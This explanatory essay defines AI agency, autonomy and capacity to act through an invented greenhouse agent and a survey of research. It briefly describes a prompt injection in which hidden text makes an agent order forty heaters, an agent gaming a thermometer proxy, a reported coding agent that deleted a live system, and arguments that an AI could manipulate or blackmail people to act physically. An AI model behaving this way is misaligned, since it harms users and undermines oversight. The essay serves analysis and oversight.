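# What an AI system can do in the world, whether it has aims of its own, and how people hand it control

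## Capability, capacity to act, agency and autonomy

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's capacity to act is the set of effects it can bring about in the world through the machines, accounts and authorisations that people have given it. Its agency is the extent to which aims direct its behaviour and the behaviour adapts to reach them. A system can have one with little or none of the other. A timer that opens a row of valves at six every morning changes the physical world but has no aims. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, may work towards a goal through a long conversation without affecting anything outside the chat window. Public discussion tends to confuse agency with the capacity to act, partly because the products that companies sell as "AI agents" have some of each.

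People sometimes confuse capability and autonomy with capacity to act and agency. Capability is what a model could do if somebody gave it the means, and developers try to measure it with tests. Autonomy is the extent to which a system runs without human involvement. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other, like a crude program that runs for years with nobody watching.

### One model in a greenhouse

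Take an invented case. A grower heats a greenhouse full of tomatoes and wants help from a language model.

In the advice version, the grower types in the day's temperatures and asks what to do. The model replies in text, and the grower does everything else.

In the approval version, software passes the thermometer readings and a supplier's price list to the model, which proposes purchases and valve settings. The software places an order or moves the valve only after the grower clicks a button to approve the proposal.

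In the capped version, the same orders and settings go through without a click, as long as the month's purchases stay under €500.

In the open version, the system runs day and night with no limit on the account and full control of the heating. Nobody has to start it, and nobody routinely looks at what it did.

| Version | Affordances | Permissions | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Text on the grower's screen | Answer questions | Almost none |
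| Approval | Thermometers, supplier account, valve motors | Propose; act only after a click | Low: the grower decides on each action |
| Capped | The same | Act alone, within the spending cap | Higher: the grower sets the limit and then stands back |
| Open | Thermometers, open account, the whole heating system | Act alone, at any hour, without a cap | High: no routine human involvement |

An affordance is a technical means by which a system can affect the world, such as internet access or a motor. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a certain way. A system can have one without the other. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report on how people might lose control of AI systems, gives the example of a system that can reach a social media site but lacks permission to publish posts there, or that has permission to post but cannot reach the site. In the approval version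 of the greenhouse, the valve motors already respond to the software, but the system is not authorised to use them until the grower clicks. In the capped version, if the supplier locks the account, the system still has permission to buy but no longer has the means.

The spending cap may limit only what the system is permitted to do, or it may also limit the system's capacity to act. If the grower only writes the cap into the model's instructions, the system can still place a €5,000 order and the payment will go through. If the bank enforces the cap on the card, the system can't make that purchase, whatever text the model produces.

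The model uses tools to access the account and control the valves. A tool is a function that the model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools by their direct impact into perception, reasoning and action tools. Here, fetching a thermometer reading is perception, estimating the night's heat loss is reasoning, and placing an order is action. The valve tool works through an actuator, a device such as a motor that turns a signal into physical change. The ordering tool has no actuator of its own and relies on people at the supplier to fill the order.

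Whether an AI system can act physically is separate from whether a human takes part in its decisions. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) lists the two separately as things a regulator might want to cover. Its definition of physical interaction requires sensors and effectors (actuators), while its definition of automated decision-making requires only that no human takes part in the decision. The approval version moves valves, but a person makes every decision. When the capped version makes a purchase, the decision is automated, but the system itself moves nothing.

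From the approval version onwards, the greenhouse has an AI agent. Software connects a language model to tools and runs it in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, takes it and reads the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, calls the software that runs the loop the harness, and the additional software that supplies tools and memory the scaffold. The harness turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes into new input, and it can hold an action for approval. The grower's approval button is therefore part of the harness, and removing it requires no change to the model. Reid and colleagues use the loop to decide what counts as an agent, so chess engines and self-driving cars count as agents but the advice version of the greenhouse system does not.

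Each move down the table is a delegation, in which a person or organisation decides to let a system act on its behalf.

### What the grower's decisions leave unchanged

The model is the same in all four versions. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, distinguishes a system's absolute capabilities, which are everything it could do given any set of affordances, from its contextual capabilities, which are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. A chat model in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but no contextual capability to do so. Connecting the valves does not change the model's absolute capabilities, but it widens its contextual ones, which come close to what capacity to act means here. Reachable capabilities lie between the two and include what a system could do after obtaining further affordances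 from its current position. In the paper's example, a model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find a calculator.

The model's propensities also carry over. A propensity is an inclination towards some of the behaviours a system is capable of rather than others. Suppose the model tends to give a confident answer when two thermometers disagree. In the advice version this leads to bad advice, which the grower may or may not follow, while in the open version it can leave the boiler off on a freezing night. Stein makes the general point that the language model determines how prone an agent is to misaligned behaviour, and the available tools determine whether that behaviour becomes harmful action.

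This constancy has limits. Sharkey and colleagues count the standing instructions and reference databases as part of the system, because they can alter what it can do. For example, a model with no skill at cyberattacks may show some once its instructions contain the documentation for attack software. Similarly, adding the boiler manual may make the grower's system more capable even though the model is unchanged. The same model may also behave differently in each version, since a question about heating and a live valve are different inputs. *The Loss of Control Playbook* defines propensities as the behaviours a system tends to display under real deployment conditions, including the prompts and safety mechanisms in use. On that definition, a year of good advice is only partial evidence of how the open version will behave.

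The table has no column for agency because the grower does not set it like a spending cap. The grower supplies an aim, such as healthy plants at a modest cost. In the advice version, it is hard to tell whether that aim directs what the model does, because the model gets no reading back after it answers. Once the loop is in place, the system can set a valve, read the thermometer and correct the setting, so an observer can check whether the corrections serve the plants. The aim can stay the same between the capped and open versions, although the open version can do much more damage. Theories of agency differ on what else, if anything, a system needs in order to have an aim. Reid and colleagues use "plan" for output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, and they make no claim about understanding or intent.

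A system is misaligned when it pursues a different aim from the one its developers or users intended. An agent that in effect pursues a steady thermometer reading could succeed by warming the air around the thermometer while the far rows freeze. An outsider can also supply an aim, for example through a prompt injection, in which somebody plants text that redirects an AI agent when the agent reads it. A supplier's product page might contain a hidden sentence telling any agent that reads it to order forty heaters. A self-originated aim is one that no person assigned and that does not follow from an assigned aim. Putting money aside for a purpose that serves nothing the grower or anyone else asked for would qualify, but buying a spare pump without being asked would not, because the pump helps grow the tomatoes.

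### How authors use the words

Few of these terms have a settled definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition even of "agent", and they quote two leading companies that stress different properties. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition depends on whether language models direct "their own processes and tool usage". The approval version of the greenhouse may not meet OpenAI's definition, because it cannot buy a bag of fertiliser independently; someone has to click to approve the purchase. It could still meet Anthropic's if the model chooses which readings to fetch and which tools to use.

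The meaning of "agency" varies more. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the capacity to formulate an intention and carry it out, so it depends partly on tools. The paper describes a hypothetical agent that can call only a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision, and rates it low in agency and high in autonomy. An agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy. The contrast is sound, but in the terms defined above, the two agents' tools give them different capacities to act, and the descriptions don't establish how strongly aims direct either agent.

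Other authors use agency as the name for a whole bundle. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that tend to increase it:

- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between
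- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if built to achieve a particular quantifiable objective
- long-term planning

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment, and generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle. On either list, and for Feng and colleagues too, the greenhouse system gains agency when the grower switches from the advice version to the capped one, even though its aim may not have changed. Chan and colleagues chose the word in this broad sense to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, and they insist that it shifts no responsibility away from people. Grouping the characteristics together works well enough for anticipating harm, where they matter most in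 combination, but poorly for deciding whether to disconnect a tool, restore an approval step or retrain the model.

Stein's account of reach differs from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's more than it first appears. Stein's action space is the set of actions an agent can take, as defined by its tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy also depends on how well the system can use its means and on how consequential its environment is, from a simulation, through an environment where humans carry out whatever the system suggests, to one where the system has direct physical contact. The difference matters for the advice version, which has no action tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5, a chat program that also has no tools, an efficacy of 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, because its replies can influence what people think and decide. Capacity to act, as defined above, includes this kind of influence,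 though in the advice version every effect on the plants passes through the grower's judgement. The capped version's purchases are hard to place in any of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's three kinds of environment, because no human needs to approve or place them, yet they involve no direct handling of physical objects.

The same two authors note that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its environment and tools. In their ratings, a system's score on one dimension is also a poor guide to its score on another. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for efficacy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for efficacy and 3 for generality. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has the same autonomy rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but its efficacy rating is 1 and Claude's is 3. These ratings are the authors' judgements of particular systems, several of them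 now old, rather than measurements.

Goal complexity is the closest property to agency in both frameworks, but the two are only loosely related. Stein describes it as the ability to pursue high-level objectives by breaking them down and adapting the plan over time, and traces it to the model and its memory, so it is largely a matter of capability. Being able to follow a two-hundred-step plan does not make a model more strongly driven by an aim. The top level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale adds the ability to generate one's own goals. This puts self-generated goals at the top of a scale of difficulty, even though such a goal could be much simpler than an assigned one like running a greenhouse through a winter. Chan and colleagues' goal-directedness fits agency better because it concerns how much an objective shapes behaviour, regardless of how hard the objective is.

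Autonomy is the least troublesome of these terms. Feng and colleagues describe it as a design decision about user involvement, which they divide into five levels, and Stein treats it as a matter of how people configure a system. Chan and colleagues leave the word off their list because it combines several things they want to separate, but they say it corresponds most closely to directness of impact. In their view, factory robots that follow a fixed routine without an operator have autonomy but not agency.

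| Source | Capability | Capacity to act | Agency | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Capability | "Agency", as far as it depends on tools | "Agency", as far as it depends on intention | Autonomy |
| Stein | Part of goal complexity | Action space | Part of goal complexity | Autonomy |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Generality; part of efficacy and of goal complexity | Efficacy | Part of goal complexity | Autonomy |
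| Chan and colleagues | No separate term | Directness of impact, in part | Goal-directedness, with underspecification and long-term planning | Directness of impact |

"Capability" and "affordance" can swap meanings. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, uses "affordances" for a system's components and design, and "capabilities" for executing code and altering an agent's permissions. In that usage, a rule that limits the capability to execute code would apply to what the deployed system can do, so an operator might comply by disconnecting a tool. Under the definition of capability given above, the same rule would require a model that is worse at programming.

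## How a system affects the world

A language model on its own only produces output, usually text. For that output to have an effect such as heating a greenhouse or paying a supplier, other software has to act on it, and often a company, a machine or a person has to respond as well.

### From request to result

Suppose the version of the greenhouse agent with a €500 monthly cap is about to buy ten bags of fertiliser. The purchase takes five steps, and something can stop it at each of the first four.

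1. **The model writes a request.** The software has already given it a list of tools and the details each one needs, so it produces a short structured text: place an order, fertiliser, ten bags. Nothing outside the model has changed yet. The model may decline to write the request, since developers train models to refuse some tasks.
2. **The harness checks the request.** It rejects a request that names a missing tool or leaves out the quantity. It then applies the grower's rules, which may allow the order, block it or hold it for approval.
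3. **The tool runs with stored credentials.** A small program logs in to the supplier's site with a password or digital key that the grower saved earlier. The model never needs to see the key. If the grower has deleted it, the order fails, and the program may also contain limits of its own, such as a maximum quantity.
4. **An outside service or an actuator responds.** The supplier's computer checks the key and the stock, and the bank decides whether to pay. Had the request been for a valve, the motor's controller could reject an unsafe setting, and a mechanical stop could block the movement whatever the software did.
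5. **The result returns to the model.** The tool passes back an order number or an error message, the harness adds it to the text the model reads, and the model chooses its next action. The harness can withhold the result or end the loop here, but it cannot undo the order.

Those who can refuse have different information. The harness can use the whole conversation, including the grower's instructions. The supplier receives a valid key and an order, which look the same whether the grower or the model chose the fertiliser. The bank has an account and an amount, so it can enforce the cap but can't tell that the grower wanted one bag rather than ten. The third step can also fail to stop anything. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* lists the risk that a badly built tool performs a privileged action without properly checking who asked for it or whether they had permission.

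The harness's rules work best for narrow tools. A request to transfer cryptocurrency has an obvious meaning, so a rule can block that tool by name, but a request to click on a certain point of the screen could close an advert or confirm a payment. According to Stein, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a settings file to permit or block specific tools and requires user review for riskier general-purpose tools, such as those that fetch data from websites. Stein expects that review to become arduous if general-purpose tools keep growing in popularity.

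The model receives information about what happened only through the fifth step. If the supplier accepts the order but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the model may order again. If a valve sticks but its controller reports success, the model will continue as though the heating were working until a thermometer reading shows that it isn't.

### Software, money, machines and people

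An AI system can affect the world most directly through software, because many things of value exist only as data. An agent that can edit files and run code can change a company's records without further help. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was assigned to fix a routine bug but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

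Some software actions matter because of the standing of the person or organisation in whose name they are taken. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* lists "official communication" separately from other things agents do, such as running code, operating a computer and making business transactions. The term covers publishing statements that formally represent an organisation to customers, regulators or courts, with no human oversight. Sending such a statement is technically no harder than sending any other text.

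An account gives a system some of that standing. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) calls this authority. A broker, for example, has to understand the market but also needs the authority to trade up to a set limit. A system with money can pay for work that none of its tools can do. The greenhouse agent has no tool for replacing a broken pane, but it can pay a glazier.

An AI system can cause physical movement by sending requests to machines, but Sifakis doubts that current agents can do much this way. Sifakis writes that they offer low-reliability services, mainly in digital worlds, and fail when they meet the unpredictability of the physical one. In Sifakis's view, safety-critical work needs failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in a hundred million hours, which AI components cannot currently reach. This is a strong reason not to rely on a model to drive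 a car, but a weaker reason not to let one set a heating valve, because the valve's motor and controller already do the physical work and the model only supplies a number.

People are the most flexible channel, since a person can go almost anywhere and handle almost anything. A system can pay, persuade or mislead them, and it needs only a way to send them messages. Even the advice version of the greenhouse system can act through the grower.

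### Acting without a body

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the book's website, argues that lacking a body would do little to stop an AI from affecting the physical world. A system with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer. It can get help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or simply asking, much as some crime bosses have run their empires from prison. It could also take over robots by hacking or by persuading people, or companies might put it in charge of them. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that a superintelligent system would need no robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

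Yudkowsky and Soares's examples include the many users who demanded that OpenAI bring back GPT-4o, a model known for flattering them, and the hundreds of people who turned up for a Halloween parade that a language model had invented. These cases suggest that a model's text can get many people to act. But by Yudkowsky and Soares's account, neither model was trying to, so the examples don't show that a system could pick a group of people and steer them towards a chosen end. It is a reasonable inference, but only an inference, that a capable system would do better if it tried.

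The claim about remote work is hard to dispute, because much paid work already happens through a screen. But working through other people slows a system down. It can move the valve within seconds, but the glazier it books doesn't come until Thursday, and before then the grower can notice the booking and cancel it. When a plan needs several people to act in sequence, their delays add up.

Helpers also want payment or a good reason to help, and they misunderstand, haggle and change their minds. A newly deployed AI system lacks the loyal associates and the reputation for carrying out threats that a crime boss has when he enters prison, although a popular system has millions of users it can ask for help.

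Intermediaries also leave records. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists, in fields from cybersecurity to human-rights investigation, and list twelve kinds of trace that might reveal an AI system operating outside human control, including conversations that users publish, procurement records and network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models. They rate published conversations high for both feasibility and value, but rate the search for unexpected connections or copies of a system low for feasibility unless regulators give investigators access. This work is exploratory, and nobody has validated it against a confirmed case of lost control, because there hasn't been one. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's hardware leaves fewer outside traces. Traces are also of little use unless someone looks at them, and Bollinger and colleagues found that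 operators review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful.

How much protection these frictions give depends on the errand. A supplier fills a paid order for fertiliser without asking why, so ordinary commerce gives a system access to many people who will cooperate for a listed price. A laboratory worker has more reason to question a strange request, because of their training, colleagues and legal duties. A system could split a dangerous task into errands that each look harmless, but this would require more helpers, take longer and create more chances for something to go wrong.

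Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that a system can have physical effects without a body. It is much less certain whether it could have them quickly and without anyone noticing. That depends on how far its abilities exceed those of the people it deals with. The system also faces fewer obstacles whenever people connect a machine directly to it, because that removes a person who might have refused.

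### Empowerment

A list of channels does not measure how much a system can do with them. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposes a general measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. It starts from the observation that sugar helps a bacterium in much the same way that money helps a person, by providing more options. In the board game Othello, players do well on average when they keep many moves available. Counting moves is not enough in general, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results, so the paper uses information theory.

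Their measure uses mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another, in bits. Here it is how much the later state *S* reveals about the actions *A*:

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

*H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the later state for an observer who doesn't know the actions, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows them. The result depends on how the agent chooses its actions, since an agent that always does the same thing reveals nothing. Empowerment is the highest value that any way of choosing could give:

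Empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability of choosing each possible sequence of actions. Because empowerment is the maximum over all choices of *p*(*a*), it describes what an agent could do rather than what it does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, compare it to owning a corkscrew, which most people would prefer to have even with no bottle to open.

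The calculation is simple when each action has one certain result, because knowing the action then removes all uncertainty about the outcome and *H*(*S* | *A*) is zero. *H*(*S*) is highest when the agent makes every reachable outcome equally likely, and for *N* outcomes it equals log₂ *N*. A valve whose eight settings produce eight different temperatures gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If each temperature comes from two of the eight settings, only four outcomes are distinguishable, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A stuck valve has one outcome, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

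Unreliable intermediaries lower the score. Suppose the agent asks a worker to open or close a vent. A worker who always complies gives the agent 1 bit. If the worker does the opposite one time in ten, the figure drops to about 0.53. If the worker arrives only after the period under study has ended, the agent gets nothing from that channel. An assessor therefore has to fix a time horizon and a level of detail first. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) does this in treating empowerment as a property of an agent together with its environment. The score also depends on whether the assessor counts only the final state or, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) do in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, the whole course of events. Two successive settings of the eight-position valve can produce only eight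 final temperatures, but they allow 64 different courses, which is 6 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues took *S* to be the state of the agent's own sensors, so control the agent cannot perceive is not counted. This suits their interest in how animals adapt, but it would mislead anyone assessing risk. Control over a boiler that the agent can turn on but not monitor would score zero, even though the agent could ruin the crop with it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use states of the environment instead.

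Changing *S* does not make the measure account for stakes, because the formula has no term for how much an outcome matters to anyone. A lamp with eight brightness settings scores 3 bits, while a switch that can cut off a city's power scores 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues recognised this, and noted that an agent evolving to maximise empowerment would keep the ability to produce a flash in the dark, whether or not the flash was useful.

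Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a stronger version. They construct environments in which one interface gives a person unlimited control over details that are irrelevant to any goal the person might have, while another lets the person attain every such goal. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment could choose the first. They also compare empowerment with goal-based measures, which start from a list of goals and use the probability that the person would attain each one by pursuing it. In simulations of random environments, empowerment and the goal-based measures agreed on the best state only about half the time. The goal-based approach requires someone to write the list, a step that empowerment was meant to avoid. Assessing harm also requires someone to decide separately how bad each outcome would be.

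Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, applied the idea to systems that work through text. They drop the maximum and estimate how much an agent's actual actions reveal about later states, so their score reflects the agent's skill and habits as well as its means. In one experiment, agents had to find login details on a hidden page of a shopping site before they could manage the site. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The negative score comes from the approximation, since true mutual information cannot be negative. A measure of access should rise at login, as this one did, and Song and colleagues suggest using it to spot such moments without listing them in advance.

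In other tests, the score was misleading. Agents running on one Qwen model often left the test site for real websites, which raised their scores even though they failed their tasks. In a simulated retail job that every model did badly, the smaller models scored higher because their invented tool calls produced a variety of error messages. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure doesn't capture indirect influence on what others believe and decide, so it leaves out much of what a system might achieve through people.

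### What 177,436 public tools can do

Stein catalogued the tools that developers publish for agents and counted how often people download them. The study, from the UK AI Security Institute, covers November 2024 to February 2026. It looks at tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools in this standard form. Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates and anything that was not a working server with clearly defined tools left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

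A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified each tool as perception, reasoning or action. It also classified each server as narrow-purpose, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, or general-purpose, such as one that controls a web browser. To check the labels, Stein had people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning classify samples without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels, with a kappa of 0.7 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). They agreed on 72% of the generality labels, with a kappa of only 0.3, so the figures for general-purpose tools are less reliable.

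Stein measured popularity by monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, two public registries from which programmers install code. Only 3,854 of the servers had download data.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published tools | About 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from registered companies' servers | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
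| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers able to make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Action tools have grown more in what people install than in what developers publish. Perception tools still make up about half of the catalogue and action tools 36%. The early growth came mainly from tools for particular programs, and the later growth from tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. Servers that can act made up 94% of general-purpose downloads, whereas 95% of the perception tools that people downloaded work in narrow settings. The tools that work in the widest range of settings are therefore also the ones whose individual requests are hardest to judge in advance.

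Stein also roughly estimated the stakes by matching each tool to an occupation in a US Department of Labor database. The database includes a survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and money. Most action tools belong to medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration, and software work accounts for 67% of all tools. Finance is the main exception, with more action tools than expected given its high stakes. The method can overstate the stakes because each tool gets the score of a whole occupation, even when it handles a minor part of the job. For example, the medical tools process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

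Based on the payment figures, Stein pointed to a trend towards tools for paying in cryptocurrency, where regulators have less oversight and users have fewer ways to reverse a transfer. The count shows that many more developers have built tools that let agents pay, but it doesn't measure how many payments agents made or for how much.

The download figures have a similar weakness, because a download is an installation and the agent may never call the tool. Stein also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has fifteen action tools and five perception tools, one download adds fifteen to the action count and five to the perception count, even if the agent only reads web pages. Part of the rise to 65% could therefore come from popular servers that bundle many action tools. The timing is also imprecise, because Stein recorded the tools on older servers as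 of 1 October 2025 and applied that record to earlier downloads.

The data also leave out remote servers, private copies and the built-in connections in products such as Claude's chat app. They count every fresh installation on a new virtual machine, so one programmer can add many downloads. Stein cautions that the numbers may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what organisations rely on every day. As a check, Stein compared them with Smithery's usage records. Computing tools made up 80% of use there and 90% of downloads, which suggests that the download data are modestly biased towards programmers.

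The catalogue omits private tools, so it is a lower limit on what agents can do. It also doesn't show how agents use general-purpose tools. A download of a browser tool looks the same whether the agent uses it to read the news or to spend money with a saved card.

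## What it means for a system to have aims

What an AI agent does with a browser tool and a saved card depends partly on its aims, if it has any. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about when software has aims. Some say a system has an aim whenever assuming it has one is a good way to predict what it does, a test that a thermostat can pass. Others ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The most demanding accounts require something like an organism that has to maintain its own existence, and current AI agents do not meet that requirement.

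### Aims as a way of predicting behaviour

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, an observer works from the thing's materials and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as its makers intended, so almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

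In Dennett's view, to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. A chess computer qualifies because an opponent who knows nothing about its program can assume that it wants to win and rule out most of its legal moves, often leaving only half a dozen or so. A thermostat only barely qualifies. The strategy correctly predicts that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough, but the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same device connected to other equipment could regulate the water in a tank.

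Dennett attributes aims to a system only if doing so helps an observer predict its behaviour. He excludes a lectern that "wants" to stay at the centre of the civilised world and therefore doesn't move, because the observer could already predict that it would stay put. He also holds that aims exist even for observers who know enough physics to predict behaviour without them. He imagines Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords. They would still miss something if they failed to see that the broker could have ordered the same 500 shares in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. Adopting the intentional stance is a choice, but Dennett holds that how well it works is an objective fact.

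*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds what it calls a unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but saying that the animal wants food unites them. By this standard, saying that a simple thermostat wants something adds little, because one mechanism already explains everything it does. It adds more to say this of a greenhouse agent that responds to a cold night by opening a valve, ordering fuel or emailing a glazier.

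Dennett then improves the thermostat by giving it an eye that can spot shivering occupants, an ear and some knowledge of geography, and by having it buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. This 1981 thought experiment comes close to describing the greenhouse agent. Dennett argues that each new connection makes the device harder to move to a different job without changing its insides, and so makes it more reasonable to say that its beliefs are about heat and this particular room. This argument fits a language model awkwardly, because new instructions are enough to move the model from a greenhouse to a shop. It makes more sense to attribute the aim of growing tomatoes to the whole assembled system, including its instructions, than to the model.

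### Whether different effects would change the behaviour

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock of the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay as it was if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the rock to show how a definition can go wrong if it considers only what a system actually does, since the rock is very good at stopping water, but only by accident.

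Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse standing between two squares on slippery ice. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. Choosing left now gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its rule for choosing depends on where its choices lead, which is evidence that it is trying to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure in which an experimenter varies how each part of a system works and records which other parts change in response. Under certain assumptions, the experimenter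 can use the pattern of responses to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

On this account, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The finished program no longer adapts, but training in a different environment would have produced a different program.

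Whether a chess program has aims depends on how it works. If someone announced that checkmate now loses the game, a program with the rules built in would keep playing ordinary chess, while one that takes the rules as input and searches for moves that win under them would play differently.

Like the finished reinforcement-learning program, an AI agent usually works with fixed parameters, the numbers that training sets and that determine its output. But the loop adds the result of each action to the text the model reads. Suppose an electrician crosses the wires of the greenhouse valve, so that a request to open it closes it. If the agent notices the temperature falling, infers the fault and reverses its requests, it has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions without retraining. If it keeps requesting more heat, it has failed in the same way as the thermostat. Two agents could differ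 on this, and one agent could adapt to some faults but not others, so someone has to test whether a given agent adapts to a given fault.

### Having something to maintain

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), start from biology. They define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and helps to sustain itself as a result. This requires:

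- individuality: the system itself produces the distinction between it and its surroundings
- interactional asymmetry: the system actively modulates its exchanges with the surroundings and does not merely undergo them
- normativity: the system regulates those exchanges by norms that its own organisation generates, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard

A bacterium that swims towards food has all of these properties, because it builds and repairs its own membrane, propels itself, and needs the food to survive. A person with Parkinson's disease produces their own tremor, but the tremor isn't an action because it doesn't follow any norm of theirs. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten gets something it needs, but the mother is the one acting.

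Barandiaran and colleagues think people call a robot an agent because its parts are joined into one moving thing and its designer judges its performance useful, and that both reasons depend on an observer. By the same reasoning, a thermostat, a chess program and the greenhouse agent don't count as agents under the definition. The grower decides that the software, the account and the valves make up one system, and decides what temperature counts as success. The definition doesn't require a system to be alive, so an artificial system that maintained itself could qualify. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) traces this kind of agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

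Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies a similar view to AI and reaches a much stronger conclusion. Organisms continually manufacture themselves, so they have their own basic goal of staying alive. An algorithm gets its objective, data and computing environment from people, and always acts on somebody else's behalf. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes and choose among tasks without direct human involvement, but holds that even the most capable language model will never set its own goals, because it has a predetermined task such as completing phrases.

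That last step is weak. Developers trained the model to complete phrases, but other things may also direct the finished system's behaviour. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people pursue many things that don't help them reproduce. Jaeger could answer that people have lives to maintain while a program has nothing at stake. That may be a good reason to deny that a program's aims are really its own, but it doesn't suggest that the program would pursue them less effectively.

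| Account | Thermostat | Chess program | Current AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Has beliefs and desires in a minimal sense | Has them | Has them if assuming them predicts its behaviour well |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent, unless its design process counts as part of it | An agent if it would respond to changed rules | An agent if it adapts when its actions have different effects |
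| Barandiaran and colleagues; Jaeger | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |

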